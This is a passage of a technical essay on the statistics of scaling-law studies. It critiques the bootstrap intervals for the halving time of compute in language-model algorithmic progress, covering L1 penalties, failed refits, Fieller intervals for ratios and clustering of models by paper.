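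An L1 penalty causes a similar problem. Das and Lahiri review earlier proofs that the ordinary residual bootstrap fails for L1-penalized linear regression when any true coefficient is zero, and that resampling whole data points also needs a correction. Bach's *Model-Consistent Sparse Estimation through the Bootstrap* (2009) shows that, for one way of setting the penalty, the chance of an irrelevant variable entering the fit does not fall to zero as the dataset grows. Bach therefore keeps only the variables whose coefficients are nonzero in every resample. It would help to know how often each coefficient in the language-model study was zero across the resamples, especially α_year, which does not differ significantly from zero.

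Das and Lahiri also measured how often 90% intervals contained the true coefficients, using 1,000 simulated datasets for each setting. With 100 data points and ten coefficients, four of them truly zero, intervals from resampled residuals contained the true value 47% to 90% of the time, depending on the coefficient and the type of noise. Intervals from resampled data points did better, at 68% to 88%. With 1,000 data points, they contained the nonzero coefficients about 90% of the time, but with one type of noise they contained the zero coefficients only 75% to 78% of the time. The perturbation bootstrap, which corrects for the penalty, achieved 88% to 92% with 1,000 data points.

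These results show that, in a dataset of roughly this size, a nominal 90% interval can contain the true value far less than 90% of the time. They are for individual coefficients in a linear regression, so they don't give the coverage of an interval for a halving time, which combines four coefficients of a nonlinear law.

### Refits that stop in the wrong place

Unlike a straight line, the augmented scaling law has no formula for the best fit, so an optimizer starts from initial coefficients and improves them step by step until further steps gain almost nothing. The problem is also non-convex, so the error can have several low points and the optimizer may stop at one that isn't the lowest. If some refits stop at poor solutions, the halving times can spread out too much. The interval is too narrow if all the refits start from the same point and barely leave it.

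The second problem affected DeepMind's 2022 scaling law, which Ho and colleagues used as the basis for their own. It is often called the Chinchilla law, after a model that DeepMind trained according to its findings. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated an exponent for how fast the best model size grows with the compute budget, and reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues tried to reproduce this without the original data. They reconstructed 245 training runs from a published chart, reading the losses from the colors of the dots, and left out five outliers.

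Their 4,000 resamples gave a standard error of 0.018 and an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, roughly 50 times the width of the original. Since the width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, an interval as narrow as the original would have needed about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500. Restoring the five outliers raised the standard error from 0.018 to 0.032.

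A lead author of the 2022 paper later explained that the interval was so narrow because the team had averaged the errors over the training runs instead of adding them up. Averaging doesn't change which coefficients fit best, but it makes every improvement in the fit hundreds of times smaller, small enough to trigger the optimizer's stopping rule too early. During the bootstrap, the coefficients hardly moved from their starting values, so nearly every resample gave the same exponent. The original estimate was also wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues got 0.513, more than three standard errors above the narrow interval. The old fit implied about 70 training tokens per parameter for the best model, while the new one implied about 20, the ratio DeepMind had used for Chinchilla.

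Ho and colleagues also minimize an average error, but their intervals are wide, so their refits evidently did move. Still, the preprint shows a sign of poor fits. One of the laws tested for comparison, which uses total compute instead of separate terms for size and data, has a prediction error of 0.72 in the preprint and 0.055 in the published version. Most of the other laws' errors changed by less than a fifth. The preferred law has an error of 0.049 and explains 91% of the variation, so the variance of the losses must be about 0.54. Predicting the average loss for every model would give an error equal to that variance, so an error of 0.72 is worse. Corrections to the data could explain the change between versions, but a failed fit in the preprint is more likely.

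This failure shows why the fitting needs checking, but it doesn't show that the preferred law had the same problem, and the comparison law does not contribute to the headline interval. The usual precaution is to start each refit from several sets of values and keep the best result. Besiroglu and colleagues used a grid of 4,500 starting points for the original Chinchilla data. For the resamples, they used a different optimizer, which got very close to the minimum without the grid.

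### Testing the interval by simulation

A simulation could show whether the 95% interval for the halving time has 95% coverage. The analyst would treat the fitted law, with its halving time of 8.7 months, as the truth and keep the real models' sizes, data and dates. The analyst would then add random errors to the predicted losses to create an artificial dataset, run the whole procedure on it, including the choice of penalty and all the resampling, and check whether the interval contained 8.7 months. Repeating this for 1,000 artificial datasets would measure the coverage to within about 1.4 percentage points.

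Ho and colleagues report no such test in either version of their study. A test using 1,000 datasets with 1,000 resamples each would require a million refits, but a smaller one could still detect a large shortfall in coverage. If the true coverage were 75%, for example, 100 datasets would be enough to distinguish it from 95%. The artificial errors should be correlated within papers and more variable for some models than others, because independent, equally variable errors would test the bootstrap only under favorable conditions.

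## Why a ratio of uncertain numbers gives lopsided intervals

An interval for a halving time would usually be lopsided even with unlimited resamples and perfect fits, because a halving time is the reciprocal of a rate. If the compute needed for a fixed loss halves r times a year, the halving time is 12 / r months, which grows without limit as r approaches zero.

Suppose the estimated rate is 1.4 halvings a year, close to the preprint's median, and its standard error is 0.6. The 95% interval for the rate is 1.4 ± 1.96 × 0.6, or 0.22 to 2.58. Dividing 12 months by each end gives an interval of 4.7 to 54 months for the halving time. The estimated halving time is 8.6 months, which is 4 months from the lower end and 45 months from the upper end.

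With a standard error of 0.8, the interval for the rate is −0.17 to 2.97, which includes zero. A negative rate means that newer models need more compute for the same loss. The interval converts into two ranges of halving times, one above 4.0 months and one below −71 months. A halving time of −71 months means that the compute needed doubles every 71 months. A rate of zero means no progress and corresponds to an infinite halving time, where the two ranges meet.

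### Fieller's method and the delta method

Fieller's method is the standard way to get a confidence interval for a ratio of two normally distributed estimates. Let y and x be the estimates, s_y and s_x their standard errors and s_xy their covariance. If ρ is the true ratio, y − ρx should be close to zero. The method keeps every ρ for which

|y − ρx| ≤ 1.96 √(s_y² − 2ρ s_xy + ρ² s_x²)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic inequality in ρ. For a halving time, y is exactly 12 and x is the rate, so the method gives the same interval as converting the ends of the rate's interval to halving times.

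Von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, illustrate the method with a drawing. They plot x horizontally and y vertically, so that each possible ratio is the slope of a line through the origin, and draw an ellipse around the estimates to show their uncertainty. The confidence set consists of the slopes of all lines that meet the ellipse. If the ellipse doesn't touch the vertical axis, this set is an ordinary interval. If it touches the axis but doesn't contain the origin, the lines that meet it include the vertical one, whose slope is infinite, and the set has two pieces. If it contains the origin, every line meets it and the data rule out no ratio.

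The delta method replaces the curve 12 / r with its tangent at the estimate. The standard error of the halving time is then 12 / r² times the standard error of the rate, and the interval is always finite and symmetric. The table compares the two methods for a rate of 1.4 halvings a year.

| Standard error of the rate | Rate divided by standard error | Fieller's method | Delta method |
|---|---|---|---|
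| 0.2 | 7.0 | 6.7 to 11.9 months | 6.2 to 11.0 months |
| 0.4 | 3.5 | 5.5 to 19.5 months | 3.8 to 13.4 months |
| 0.6 | 2.3 | 4.7 to 54 months | 1.4 to 15.8 months |
| 0.8 | 1.75 | above 4.0 months, or below −71 | −1.0 to 18.2 months |

Hirschberg and Lye (2017), in *A graphic comparison of the Fieller and Delta intervals*, report that the two methods' intervals coincide when the denominator is more than about three standard errors from zero. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, recommends the same threshold for 95% intervals, based on simulations of how often each method's interval contains the true ratio. Even above this threshold, the endpoints of the two intervals can differ by several months, as the table shows.

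The delta method's errors are also one-sided. If the true rate were 1.4 with a standard error of 0.6, the method's 95% interval would contain the true halving time about 90% of the time, and in nearly all the misses the true value would be above the interval. A sample that overestimates the rate gives a halving time that is too short and, because of the r² in the formula, an interval that is too narrow.

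According to a theorem Franz describes, any method that always gives finite intervals for a ratio can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence level. In one of his examples, from an experiment whose denominator was barely distinguishable from zero, Fieller's method gave an upper limit of 498, while all the other methods gave limits below 10. Publishing a ratio only when its Fieller interval is finite doesn't avoid the problem, because the published intervals can then have arbitrarily low coverage.

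### Negative rates in a sorted list of halving times

Ordinary bootstrap intervals, which come from sorting the resampled halving times, are always finite. Sorting works if every resampled rate is positive, because taking reciprocals then only reverses the order. But a resample with a rate of −0.1 halvings per year has a halving time of −120 months. It belongs next to the resamples with the slowest progress, yet sorting puts it at the other end of the list, beyond the fastest.

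In the example with a standard error of 0.8, about 4% of normally distributed draws have a negative rate, and therefore a negative halving time. Sorting the halving times of all the draws gives a 95% interval of −36 to 63 months. This interval includes a halving time of one day, which the data rule out. It also excludes the possibility of no progress (an infinite halving time), even though the data are compatible with it. The median falls from 8.6 to 8.1 months because the negative halving times are sorted below the shortest positive ones, as if they meant the fastest progress.

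A few negative draws can distort the interval in a way that readers can't detect from the published numbers. With a standard error of 0.6, only 1% of draws are negative, but sorting the draws gives an interval of 4.4 to 39 months instead of 4.7 to 54, so the upper end is 15 months too low.

Ho and colleagues report an interval of this kind in a footnote to the preprint. They refit their law to the 127 non-transformer models and got a halving time of 8.8 months, with a 95% interval of −30.6 to 34.8 months. They correctly conclude that the estimate is extremely noisy and not statistically significant, but the interval is misleading because it includes halving times of a few days and excludes zero and every other rate between −0.39 and 0.34 halvings a year.

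If the endpoints are percentiles of sorted halving times, as they seem to be, about 2.5% of the resamples had rates between −0.39 and zero halvings a year, and another 2.5% had rates between zero and 0.34. A reader can't work out the interval for the rate from these endpoints alone, because it also depends on how many of the other 95% were negative. In the published version, Ho and colleagues give a 90% interval of −11.7 to 8.0 months for the same subset. This interval is narrower, but it excludes all rates between −1.03 and 1.5 halvings a year, including the rate implied by the preprint's estimate of 8.8 months.

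### Reporting the rate

The simplest remedy is to take percentiles of the rate and then convert them to halving times. If both percentiles are positive, the result is an ordinary interval in months. If the interval for the rate includes zero, the analyst can leave it in halvings per year, where "−0.2 to 3.0" is easy to understand.

Medical statisticians have had the same problem with the number needed to treat, which is how many patients must receive a treatment for one more of them to benefit. It is the reciprocal of the difference in success rates. *Confidence intervals for the number needed to treat* (Altman, 1998) gives an example where the difference is 10 percentage points, with an interval of −5 to 25. Taking reciprocals gives a number needed to treat of 10, with an interval of −20 to 4, which doesn't seem to contain 10. Altman recommends plotting such results on the scale of the difference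 and writing infinity inside the interval. The equivalent for the halving-time example would be "8.6 months (4.0 months to infinity, then a doubling every 71 months or more slowly)".

Reordering the draws is less satisfactory. *Problems with Interval Estimates of the Incremental Cost—Effectiveness Ratio* (Heitjan, Moskowitz and Whang, 1999) simulated intervals for the extra cost of a treatment divided by its extra benefit, and found that a reordered percentile bootstrap solved only part of the problem. Health economists often avoid the ratio. *Handling Uncertainty in Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* explains that they can instead plot the probability that a treatment is worth its cost at each price society might pay for health. Researchers of algorithmic progress could similarly report the share of resamples in which the compute needed falls by at least half within 12 months, and do the same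 for other periods.

Reporting the rate removes only one of the divisions, because the rate in the augmented scaling law is a sum of two ratios, each with an estimated scaling exponent as its denominator. For effective data, the preprint's ratio of 0.90 a year is 0.036 (standard error 0.023) divided by 0.040 (standard error 0.011). If the two errors were independent and normal, Fieller's method would give an interval of −0.23 to 2.77, which extends 1.1 below the estimate and 1.9 above it.

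The preprint's main result is lopsided in the same way. Its interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months per halving converts to 0.84 to 2.67 halvings a year, with a median of 1.43, so the fast side is about twice as long as the slow side. When the interval is expressed in months, the slow side is longer. The interval is closest to symmetric on a logarithmic scale, but that scale cannot represent zero or negative rates.

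### Two insignificant coefficients and a significant total

Ho and colleagues can report a significant halving time for compute, although neither α_year nor β_year is significant on its own, because the errors in the two coefficients are negatively correlated. The variance of the total growth rate is:

Var(g_C) = Var(g_N) + Var(g_D) + 2 Cov(g_N, g_D)

A negative covariance makes the total more certain. It arises because the records show how fast loss fell overall much better than they show which term of the law caused the fall.

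The next table shows how much this can matter. It uses the preprint's standard errors and assumes that the scaling exponents are known and the errors are normal. The halving time in months is 8.32 / g_C, because g_C is a rate on the natural logarithmic scale.

| Correlation between α_year and β_year | 95% interval for g_C | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.32 to 2.24 | above 3.7 months, or negative |
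| −0.5 | −0.02 to 1.94 | above 4.3 months, or negative |
| −0.8 | 0.22 to 1.70 | 4.9 to 38 months |
| −1 | 0.44 to 1.48 | 5.6 to 19 months |

Without a fairly strong negative correlation, the total would not be significant either. Even a perfect negative correlation puts the slow end of the interval at 19 months, well above the preprint's 14.3 months. The gap probably arises because the bootstrap draws are skewed, or because the scaling exponents tend to rise and fall with the yearly coefficients, which would make the ratios steadier than the coefficients.

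To illustrate the correlation, Ho and colleagues plot α_year against β_year for 1,000 resamples and state that 95.2% of the points lie to the right of the line α_year + β_year = 0. They say that when one coefficient is negative the other is positive, so that the halving time for compute is "always positive". But this is not the line of zero progress. Progress is zero when

α_year / α_param + β_year / β_data = 0

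With the preprint's exponents of 0.068 and 0.040, the growth rate is zero along the line α_year + 1.7 β_year = 0. A resample with α_year = −0.05 and β_year = 0.04 is to the left of the plotted line, but its growth rate is +0.26 a year, a halving time of about 31 months. One with α_year = 0.03 and β_year = −0.02 is to the right, but its growth rate is −0.06 a year. Each resample also has its own exponents, so no single line in the plot exactly separates progress from regress.

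The 95.2% therefore doesn't measure the share of resamples that showed progress. If it did, 4.8% of them would have negative rates, which would be too many for significance because a two-sided 95% interval excludes zero only if at most 2.5% of the resamples are on the wrong side of zero.

The true share with progress is probably higher than 95.2%. The 95% interval for β_year is −0.002 to 0.080, so most points to the left of the plotted line should have a positive β_year and a negative α_year, and some of them still have positive growth. The headline interval's lower end of 4.5 months is also evidence for a higher share. If more than 2.5% of the resamples had been negative, sorting would have made that end negative, as it did for the non-transformers. One or two of the 100 resamples could still have negative rates, so "always" is too strong. In the published version, 94.9% of points are to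 the right of the line, and the same objection applies.

### Compute and publication date rise together

Compute budgets grew throughout the period, so time and compute are positively correlated, which makes their separate effects harder to estimate. In a linear regression on two predictors with correlation c, each coefficient's standard error is 1 / √(1 − c²) times what it would be if the predictors were uncorrelated. A correlation of 0.8 raises the standard errors by 67%, and one of 0.95 more than triples them. The errors in the two coefficients also have a correlation of −c, so a fit that overestimates the effect of time tends to underestimate the effect of compute. The rate of algorithmic progress is the effect of time divided by the effect of compute. If both effects are positive, these errors move the estimated rate in the same direction, making it less precise than it would be if the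 errors were uncorrelated.

For an extreme case, suppose that every developer's compute doubled every six months, the trend that Ho and colleagues cite, and that loss fell by 6% a year in total. Let k be the scaling exponent for compute, so that loss is proportional to C^(−k). Compute grows by 1.39 a year on the natural logarithmic scale and accounts for 1.39k of the yearly fall in loss. Algorithms must account for the rest:

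g_C = (0.06 − 1.39k) / k = 0.06 / k − 1.39

The halving time is 8.2 months if k is 0.025, 5.2 months if k is 0.020, and 13.6 months if k is 0.030. A 20% error in the exponent either way can therefore move the halving time across almost the preprint's whole interval, without changing how well the law fits these imaginary records.

Developers scaled up at different rates, so models from the same year differ in size and data. These differences let the law separate the effect of time from that of compute. They are more useful if the models are otherwise similar. If the better-funded laboratories also had better algorithms, the fit would attribute some of the algorithms' benefit to compute.

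### How small exponents magnify the transformer's gain

Small scaling exponents also turn modest differences in loss into large differences in compute. Using a version of their scaling law with an extra factor for transformers, Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer lowers loss by 4.6%, with a 95% interval of 3.0% to 7.0%. The compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute an older design would need for the same improvement, had a median of 7.2 and an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. The upper end of the interval is just over twice the lower end for the loss reduction, but about 14 times the lower end for the compute gain.

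The scaling exponents explain most of the difference. If developers divide compute between size and data in the best way, loss is proportional to C^(−k), where

1/k = 1/α_param + 1/β_data

The main law's exponents give a k of about 0.025. A design that lowers loss by a fraction x cuts the compute needed by a factor of (1 − x)^(−1/k), which is a number slightly above 1 raised to about the 40th power. Ho and colleagues describe the loss as scaling roughly as C^(−1/20), but that exponent is too large for their coefficients. It is about the average of α_param and β_data, which would be right if size and data each grew in proportion to C, but then their product, and therefore compute, would grow as C². With an exponent of 1/20, a 4.6% lower loss would save only 2.6-fold instead of 7.2-fold.

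The table gives the compute gain for three values of k. The largest k, 0.15, comes from setting both exponents to 0.3, roughly the value DeepMind found in its 2022 experiments.

| Reduction in loss | k = 0.019 | k = 0.025 | k = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0% | 5.0-fold | 3.4-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 4.6% | 12-fold | 6.5-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 7.0% | 46-fold | 18-fold | 1.6-fold |

With the exponent k fixed at 0.025, the uncertainty in the loss reduction would give a range of about 3-fold to 18-fold. A resample that puts the loss reduction at 7% reaches 46-fold only if its exponent is also smaller, at about 0.019. The column for 0.15 only illustrates the sensitivity to k, because refitting the law with larger exponents would also change the estimated loss reduction.

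For a budget of 10^25 FLOP, the published version of Ho and colleagues' paper estimates a loss reduction of 5.4% and a gain of 9.6-fold, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5, although its conclusion still gives the preprint's range of 3 to 46. At 10^22 FLOP, the gain is 8.4-fold and the interval is 4.2 to 19.5, so nearly half of the upper end depends on extrapolating to budgets far above those of most models in the records. Both of the savings that Gundlach and colleagues measured directly, 7.9-fold and 29-fold, are within the preprint's interval, but this is weak support for the estimate because the interval is so wide.

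## Handling several models from the same paper

The ordinary bootstrap treats every model as an independent draw, but papers often report several models at once. In one extreme case, Ho and colleagues collected 14 models from the paper that introduced OPT, a family of language models that Meta released in 2022.

The 14 OPT models share training code, training data, an evaluation method and a publication date. An evaluation error that made losses 3% too low would affect all 14, so averaging them wouldn't remove it. Such errors would partly cancel across 14 unrelated models from 2022. The extra OPT models help show how loss depends on size, but they add little information about how good the methods of 2022 were. Counting them as 14 independent observations therefore usually makes the confidence interval for the rate of progress too narrow.

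### The limit of three models per paper

In their main analysis, Ho and colleagues keep at most three models from each paper, as Erdil and Besiroglu did for image classifiers. This removes about 50 models according to the main text, but about 35 according to an appendix.

The limit stops one paper from dominating the fit, but the bootstrap still treats the remaining two or three models as independent. The limit also discards some of the best evidence on the scaling exponents. Models from one paper often differ in size but little else, so comparing them shows the effect of size without much interference from changes in algorithms. Keeping a small, a medium and a large model would preserve much more of this evidence than keeping three of similar size.

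### A common correlation within papers

Ho and colleagues check their result with a second method that keeps all the models. It assumes that the errors of any two models from the same paper have the same correlation, ρ, and that errors from different papers are uncorrelated. For one paper with two models and another with three, the correlation matrix P is:

```
1   ρ   0   0   0
ρ   1   0   0   0
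0   0   1   ρ   ρ
0   0   ρ   1   ρ
0   0   ρ   ρ   1
```

Each paper has its own block, and every entry outside the blocks is zero. Let ε be the list of residuals for all n models, and σ² their variance. The covariance matrix is Σ = σ²P. If the errors follow a multivariate normal distribution, the likelihood of the residuals is:

f(ε) = (2π)^(−n/2) × det(Σ)^(−1/2) × exp(−½ εᵀ Σ⁻¹ ε)

Maximizing this is the same as minimizing its negative logarithm, which, apart from a constant, is:

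½ ln det(P) + (n/2) ln σ² + εᵀ P⁻¹ ε / (2σ²)

The optimizer fits ρ together with the coefficients of the scaling law. If ρ is zero, the method becomes ordinary least squares. The formula in both versions of the study has σ^(2n) instead of σ² in the last term, but this is probably a misprint. If σ were also a fitted parameter, the value of the printed formula would keep falling as ρ approached 1, and the fit would not have produced the moderate correlation that Ho and colleagues report.

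Because P consists of separate blocks, its determinant is the product of the blocks' determinants, and its inverse consists of the blocks' inverses. This saves the computer from inverting a matrix with hundreds of rows. For a block B of m models, Ho and colleagues derive the determinant by subtracting multiples of rows from one another, and the inverse from a standard identity called the Sherman–Morrison formula. The results simplify to:

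det(B) = (1 − ρ)^(m−1) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

diagonal entries of B⁻¹ = (1 + (m − 2)ρ) / [(1 − ρ)(1 + (m − 1)ρ)]

other entries of B⁻¹ = −ρ / [(1 − ρ)(1 + (m − 1)ρ)]

The estimated ρ is about 0.45. For a paper with three models, the determinant is then 0.55² × 1.9 = 0.575, and the block and its inverse are:

```
        B                          B⁻¹
1.00   0.45   0.45        1.388   −0.431   −0.431
0.45   1.00   0.45       −0.431    1.388   −0.431
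0.45   0.45   1.00       −0.431   −0.431    1.388
```

If all three losses are 0.1 higher than predicted, the sum of squares in ordinary least squares is 0.030, but εᵀB⁻¹ε is only 0.016. If the residuals are instead 0.1, 0 and −0.1, the sum of squares is 0.020 and εᵀB⁻¹ε is 0.036. Compared with ordinary least squares, the method penalizes an error shared by the whole paper less and errors in the differences between its models more. It therefore gives more weight to comparisons within papers, which provide information about size and data but not about dates.

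### Resampling whole papers

Ho and colleagues get an interval from this method by using a cluster bootstrap with 100 resamples. A cluster is a group of data points with related errors, here the models from one paper. The procedure works like the ordinary bootstrap, except that each draw picks a whole paper with all its models, and each refit estimates ρ as well as the scaling law. If a paper is drawn twice, its two copies should count as separate papers, because their identical residuals would make the estimate of ρ too high if they shared a block.

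The cluster bootstrap differs greatly from the ordinary bootstrap for a paper like OPT. In a dataset of 231 models that includes all 14 OPT models, an ordinary resample contains 14 OPT records on average, and about one resample in two million contains none. Refitting to ordinary resamples therefore shows very little about how the estimate would change if Meta had not published the paper. In a cluster bootstrap, about 37% of resamples leave out OPT, and 26% include it at least twice.

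The table compares this method with the main analysis, in both the preprint and the published version. The growth rates and the halving times in the seventh row come from applying the earlier formulas to the rounded coefficients.

| | Preprint, three per paper | Preprint, clustered | Published, three per paper | Published, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α_year | 0.004 | 0.026 | −0.001 | −0.052 |
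| α_param | 0.068 | 0.076 | 0.083 | 0.120 |
| β_year | 0.036 | 0.016 | 0.038 | 0.060 |
| β_data | 0.040 | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| Growth of effective parameters | 0.06 | 0.34 | −0.01 | −0.43 |
| Growth of effective data | 0.90 | 0.52 | 1.27 | 3.00 |
| Halving time from these coefficients | 8.7 months | 9.7 months | 6.6 months | 3.2 months |
| Reported median | 8.4 months | 8.1 months | 6.1 months | 4.5 months |
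| Reported interval | 4.5 to 14.3 (95%) | 2.9 to 13.8 (95%) | 3.3 to 11.3 (90%) | 1.5 to 9.9 (90%) |

Ho and colleagues describe the clustered results as consistent with their main estimates. The intervals overlap, but this is a weak test because the two methods use mostly the same models and should agree much more closely than two independent studies would. In the published version, the median falls from 6.1 to 4.5 months, which raises the annual factor from 3.9 to 6.3. At the fast end of the interval, the annual factor rises from 12 to 256.

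On a logarithmic scale, the clustered interval is 35% wider than the main one in the preprint and 53% wider in the published version, even though the clustered analysis uses more models. Correlation between models from the same paper may explain the extra width, but the clustered analysis also restores the models that the main analysis excludes, and the loss function that Ho and colleagues give for it has no L1 penalty. With only 100 resamples, chance also affects the endpoints. A fairer comparison would change one part of the analysis at a time.

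### Unstable clustered estimates

The clustered coefficients are much less stable than the reported medians suggest. The halving time they imply falls from 9.7 months in the preprint to 3.2 months in the published version, while in the main analysis it falls only from 8.7 to 6.6 months. In the preprint, effective parameters account for about 40% of the growth in the clustered estimates, compared with 6% in the main estimates. In the published clustered estimates, their contribution is clearly negative.

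The preprint's estimates also look unusual compared with its own resamples. Its α_year of 0.026 is close to the top of the 95% interval (−0.160 to 0.034), and its β_year of 0.016 is close to the bottom of its interval (0.005 to 0.095). In most of the refits, therefore, more of the progress must have come from the data term, and less from the parameter term, than in the fit to the original data. This fit, too, may be switching between two competing solutions.

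At least one refit in the published version probably went badly wrong. The 90% interval for β_data is 0.011 to 0.034, which would imply a standard error of about 0.007 if the refits followed a normal distribution, but Ho and colleagues report a standard error of 0.041. A single refit with a β_data of roughly 0.4 would explain the difference. One such outlier has little effect on percentiles, so it may not have distorted the interval for the halving time, but it is a reason to check the other 99 refits.

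### What a correlation of 0.45 means

Ho and colleagues say that a ρ of about 0.45 suggests the autocorrelation "is not very strong". If each model's error is the sum of an error shared by all models in the paper and an independent error of its own, ρ is the fraction of the variance that comes from the shared error. Nearly half the variance in a model's error would then come from its paper.

The design effect shows how much this matters. It is the factor by which correlation increases the variance of an estimate, compared with the same number of independent data points. For a quantity that all m models in a paper share, such as the publication date, it is:

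design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing m by the design effect gives the number of independent models that would be equally informative.

| Models from one paper | Design effect at ρ = 0.45 | Equivalent independent models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.45 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.80 | 1.8 |
| 14 | 6.85 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 2.2 |

With a correlation of 0.45, the 14 OPT models provide about as much information about the effect of the date as two independent models would. Treating them as 14 independent models would make the standard error too small by a factor of √6.85, or about 2.6.

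The table also supports the limit of three, because going from 14 models to three reduces the information about the date by less than a quarter. But three related models provide only as much information as 1.6 independent ones. If every paper contributed three, the bootstrap would understate the standard error of a paper-wide quantity by a factor of √1.9, or 1.38. The preprint's main interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, and widening it by this factor on a logarithmic scale would give about 3.6 to 17.5 months. The right correction is probably smaller, since many papers contribute only one or two models and some of the uncertainty comes from the scaling exponents.

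The design effect is different for quantities that vary within a paper. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, give a general version, the Moulton factor, which replaces ρ with the correlation between the models' scores. A model's score here is its error multiplied by the variable whose effect the analyst is estimating. If that variable is constant within each paper, the scores are as strongly correlated as the errors. But when the analyst compares large and small models from the same paper, the shared error cancels, and the variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ, or 0.55. The 14 OPT models would then be as informative about the effect of size as 25 independent models with the same range of sizes. Excluding 11 of them could therefore make the scaling exponents, on which the halving time depends, considerably less certain.

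Giving each paper its own constant in the scaling law would make it impossible to estimate progress from the records. The constants would completely absorb the error shared by a paper's models, but they would also absorb the effect of time, because those models all have the same date.

MacKinnon and colleagues consider the assumption of equal correlations "almost certainly too simple". In their more general model, an error that affects a whole cluster can affect some members more than others. For example, a test that gives models only a short stretch of text to read might hurt the results of a paper's large models more than those of its small ones. The estimate of 0.45 may depend heavily on a few papers, because a paper with 14 models contributes 91 pairs, while a paper with three models contributes only three.

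### Related models in different papers

Both remedies assume that models from different papers have independent errors. This is unlikely for papers from the same laboratory, which often share code, data, hardware and staff. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analyzed the scores of 809 models, released between late 2022 and early 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. After accounting for training compute and release period, they found large, systematic differences between developers. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft used it about 60 times as efficiently. Developer effects explained 14% to 18% of the differences in performance.

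These figures don't measure the correlation within laboratories in the older records, which use a different measure of performance. But even a weak correlation matters in a large cluster. If a laboratory published ten papers with one model each, and the errors had a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect for a quantity shared by all ten would be 1.9, the same as for three models from one paper with a correlation of 0.45. The effect on the estimated rate of progress would usually be smaller because a laboratory's papers have different dates, unless most of them came out at about the same time.

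Models can be related in other ways:

- **Model family.** Developers often build new models by giving an existing one further training. Mertens and colleagues found training-data sizes for 211 base models, which were the starting points for 770 models on a public leaderboard. Variants of one base model share most of their training, even if different developers made them.
- **Architecture.** If the scaling law is systematically wrong about transformers, the error affects nearly half the dataset.
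- **Training data.** In the published version, Ho and colleagues report that around 85% of the models trained on the benchmark's training text but not its test text. Many papers therefore used some of the same data.
- **Testing.** Ho and colleagues used one software framework for all the models they tested themselves, so any error in their procedure could affect models from several papers.

These groups overlap because a model that Ho and colleagues tested is grouped both with the other models from its paper and with the other models they tested. Resampling whole papers doesn't account for the second grouping. Merging all overlapping groups could put most of the dataset into a single cluster.

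MacKinnon and colleagues describe two-way clustering as a solution for regression models. If V₁ is the variance calculated with the first set of clusters and V₂ with the second, the combined variance is:

V = V₁ + V₂ − V₁₂

V₁₂ is the variance calculated by treating models as related only if they share both clusters. Subtracting it avoids counting those relationships twice. The method still assumes that models sharing neither cluster are independent. The subtraction can also produce a negative variance, and three overlapping sets of clusters need a formula with seven terms. The method would be difficult to use for all the relationships in the language-model records, but clustering by both paper and testing procedure should be feasible.

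### Few clusters, or very unequal ones

Larger clusters capture more of the relationships between models, but they leave fewer independent units for estimating the uncertainty. MacKinnon and colleagues explain that clusters that are too small can make intervals much too narrow, and that this gets worse as more models are added to the same clusters. Intervals can be unnecessarily wide if the clusters are too large, and with only a few clusters they can still miss the true value too often. One common rule is to try several levels of clustering and use the one with the largest standard error. For the halving time, this would mean comparing the intervals from resampling papers with those from resampling laboratories.

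Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, warn that standard tests can reject true hypotheses too often when there are only five to thirty clusters. The language-model records come from more than thirty papers, but perhaps not from more than thirty laboratories. Mertens and colleagues cluster their standard errors by developer, and one of their regressions uses 122 models from only ten developers, so those standard errors may be too small. Clustering the language models by architecture would not work, because dividing them into transformers and other models gives only two clusters.

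Cameron and colleagues study a bootstrap-t method as a remedy. For a rate of progress r with standard error s, the analyst resamples whole clusters and calculates for each resample:

t* = (r* − r) / s*

Here r* and s* are the rate and its cluster-robust standard error in the resample. If q_low and q_high are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of t*, the 95% interval for the rate runs from r − q_high × s to r − q_low × s. With few clusters, s* varies a lot between resamples. This method allows for that variation, but the percentile method that Ho and colleagues use does not. For linear regressions, MacKinnon and colleagues usually prefer the wild cluster bootstrap, which keeps the clusters and randomly flips the signs of their residuals. Resampling whole clusters works for many more kinds of model, so it is easier to apply to the nonlinear scaling law.

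Having many clusters doesn't guarantee a reliable interval. According to MacKinnon and colleagues, standard methods should work well with 500 clusters of 10 to 50 observations each, but can fail when a few clusters are much larger than the rest or have unusual values of an important variable. The language-model records have both problems. OPT has 14 models while many papers have only one or two, and the few papers from before 2017 strongly influence the slope over time because their dates are far from the average.

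The cluster jackknife, which MacKinnon and colleagues recommend for regressions, would help to identify such papers. The analyst leaves out each of the G papers in turn and refits the law. If r is the rate from all the papers and r₍g₎ the rate without paper g, the estimated variance of the rate is:

Var(r) = ((G − 1) / G) × Σ (r₍g₎ − r)²

This needs only one refit per paper, and the individual values of r₍g₎ are as useful as the total. If leaving out the OPT paper or one early paper changed the rate by 0.5 halvings per year, the estimate would depend heavily on that paper, even if the bootstrap interval looked reasonable.

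## How the choice of statistical model widens the interval

A bootstrap interval for a single statistical model doesn't include the disagreement between models. Ho and colleagues therefore compared many statistical models and combined the results to get their published interval of about 2 to 22 months.

### Fifteen structures and six penalties

Ho and colleagues wrote 15 structures for the augmented scaling law, which they call models 1 to 15. Fitting each with the six strengths of the L1 penalty made 90 specifications, which they compared by leave-one-out cross-validation. The test error is the average squared error in predicting each of the n language models from a fit to the others:

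CV = (1/n) × Σ (Lᵢ − L̂₍ᵢ₎)²

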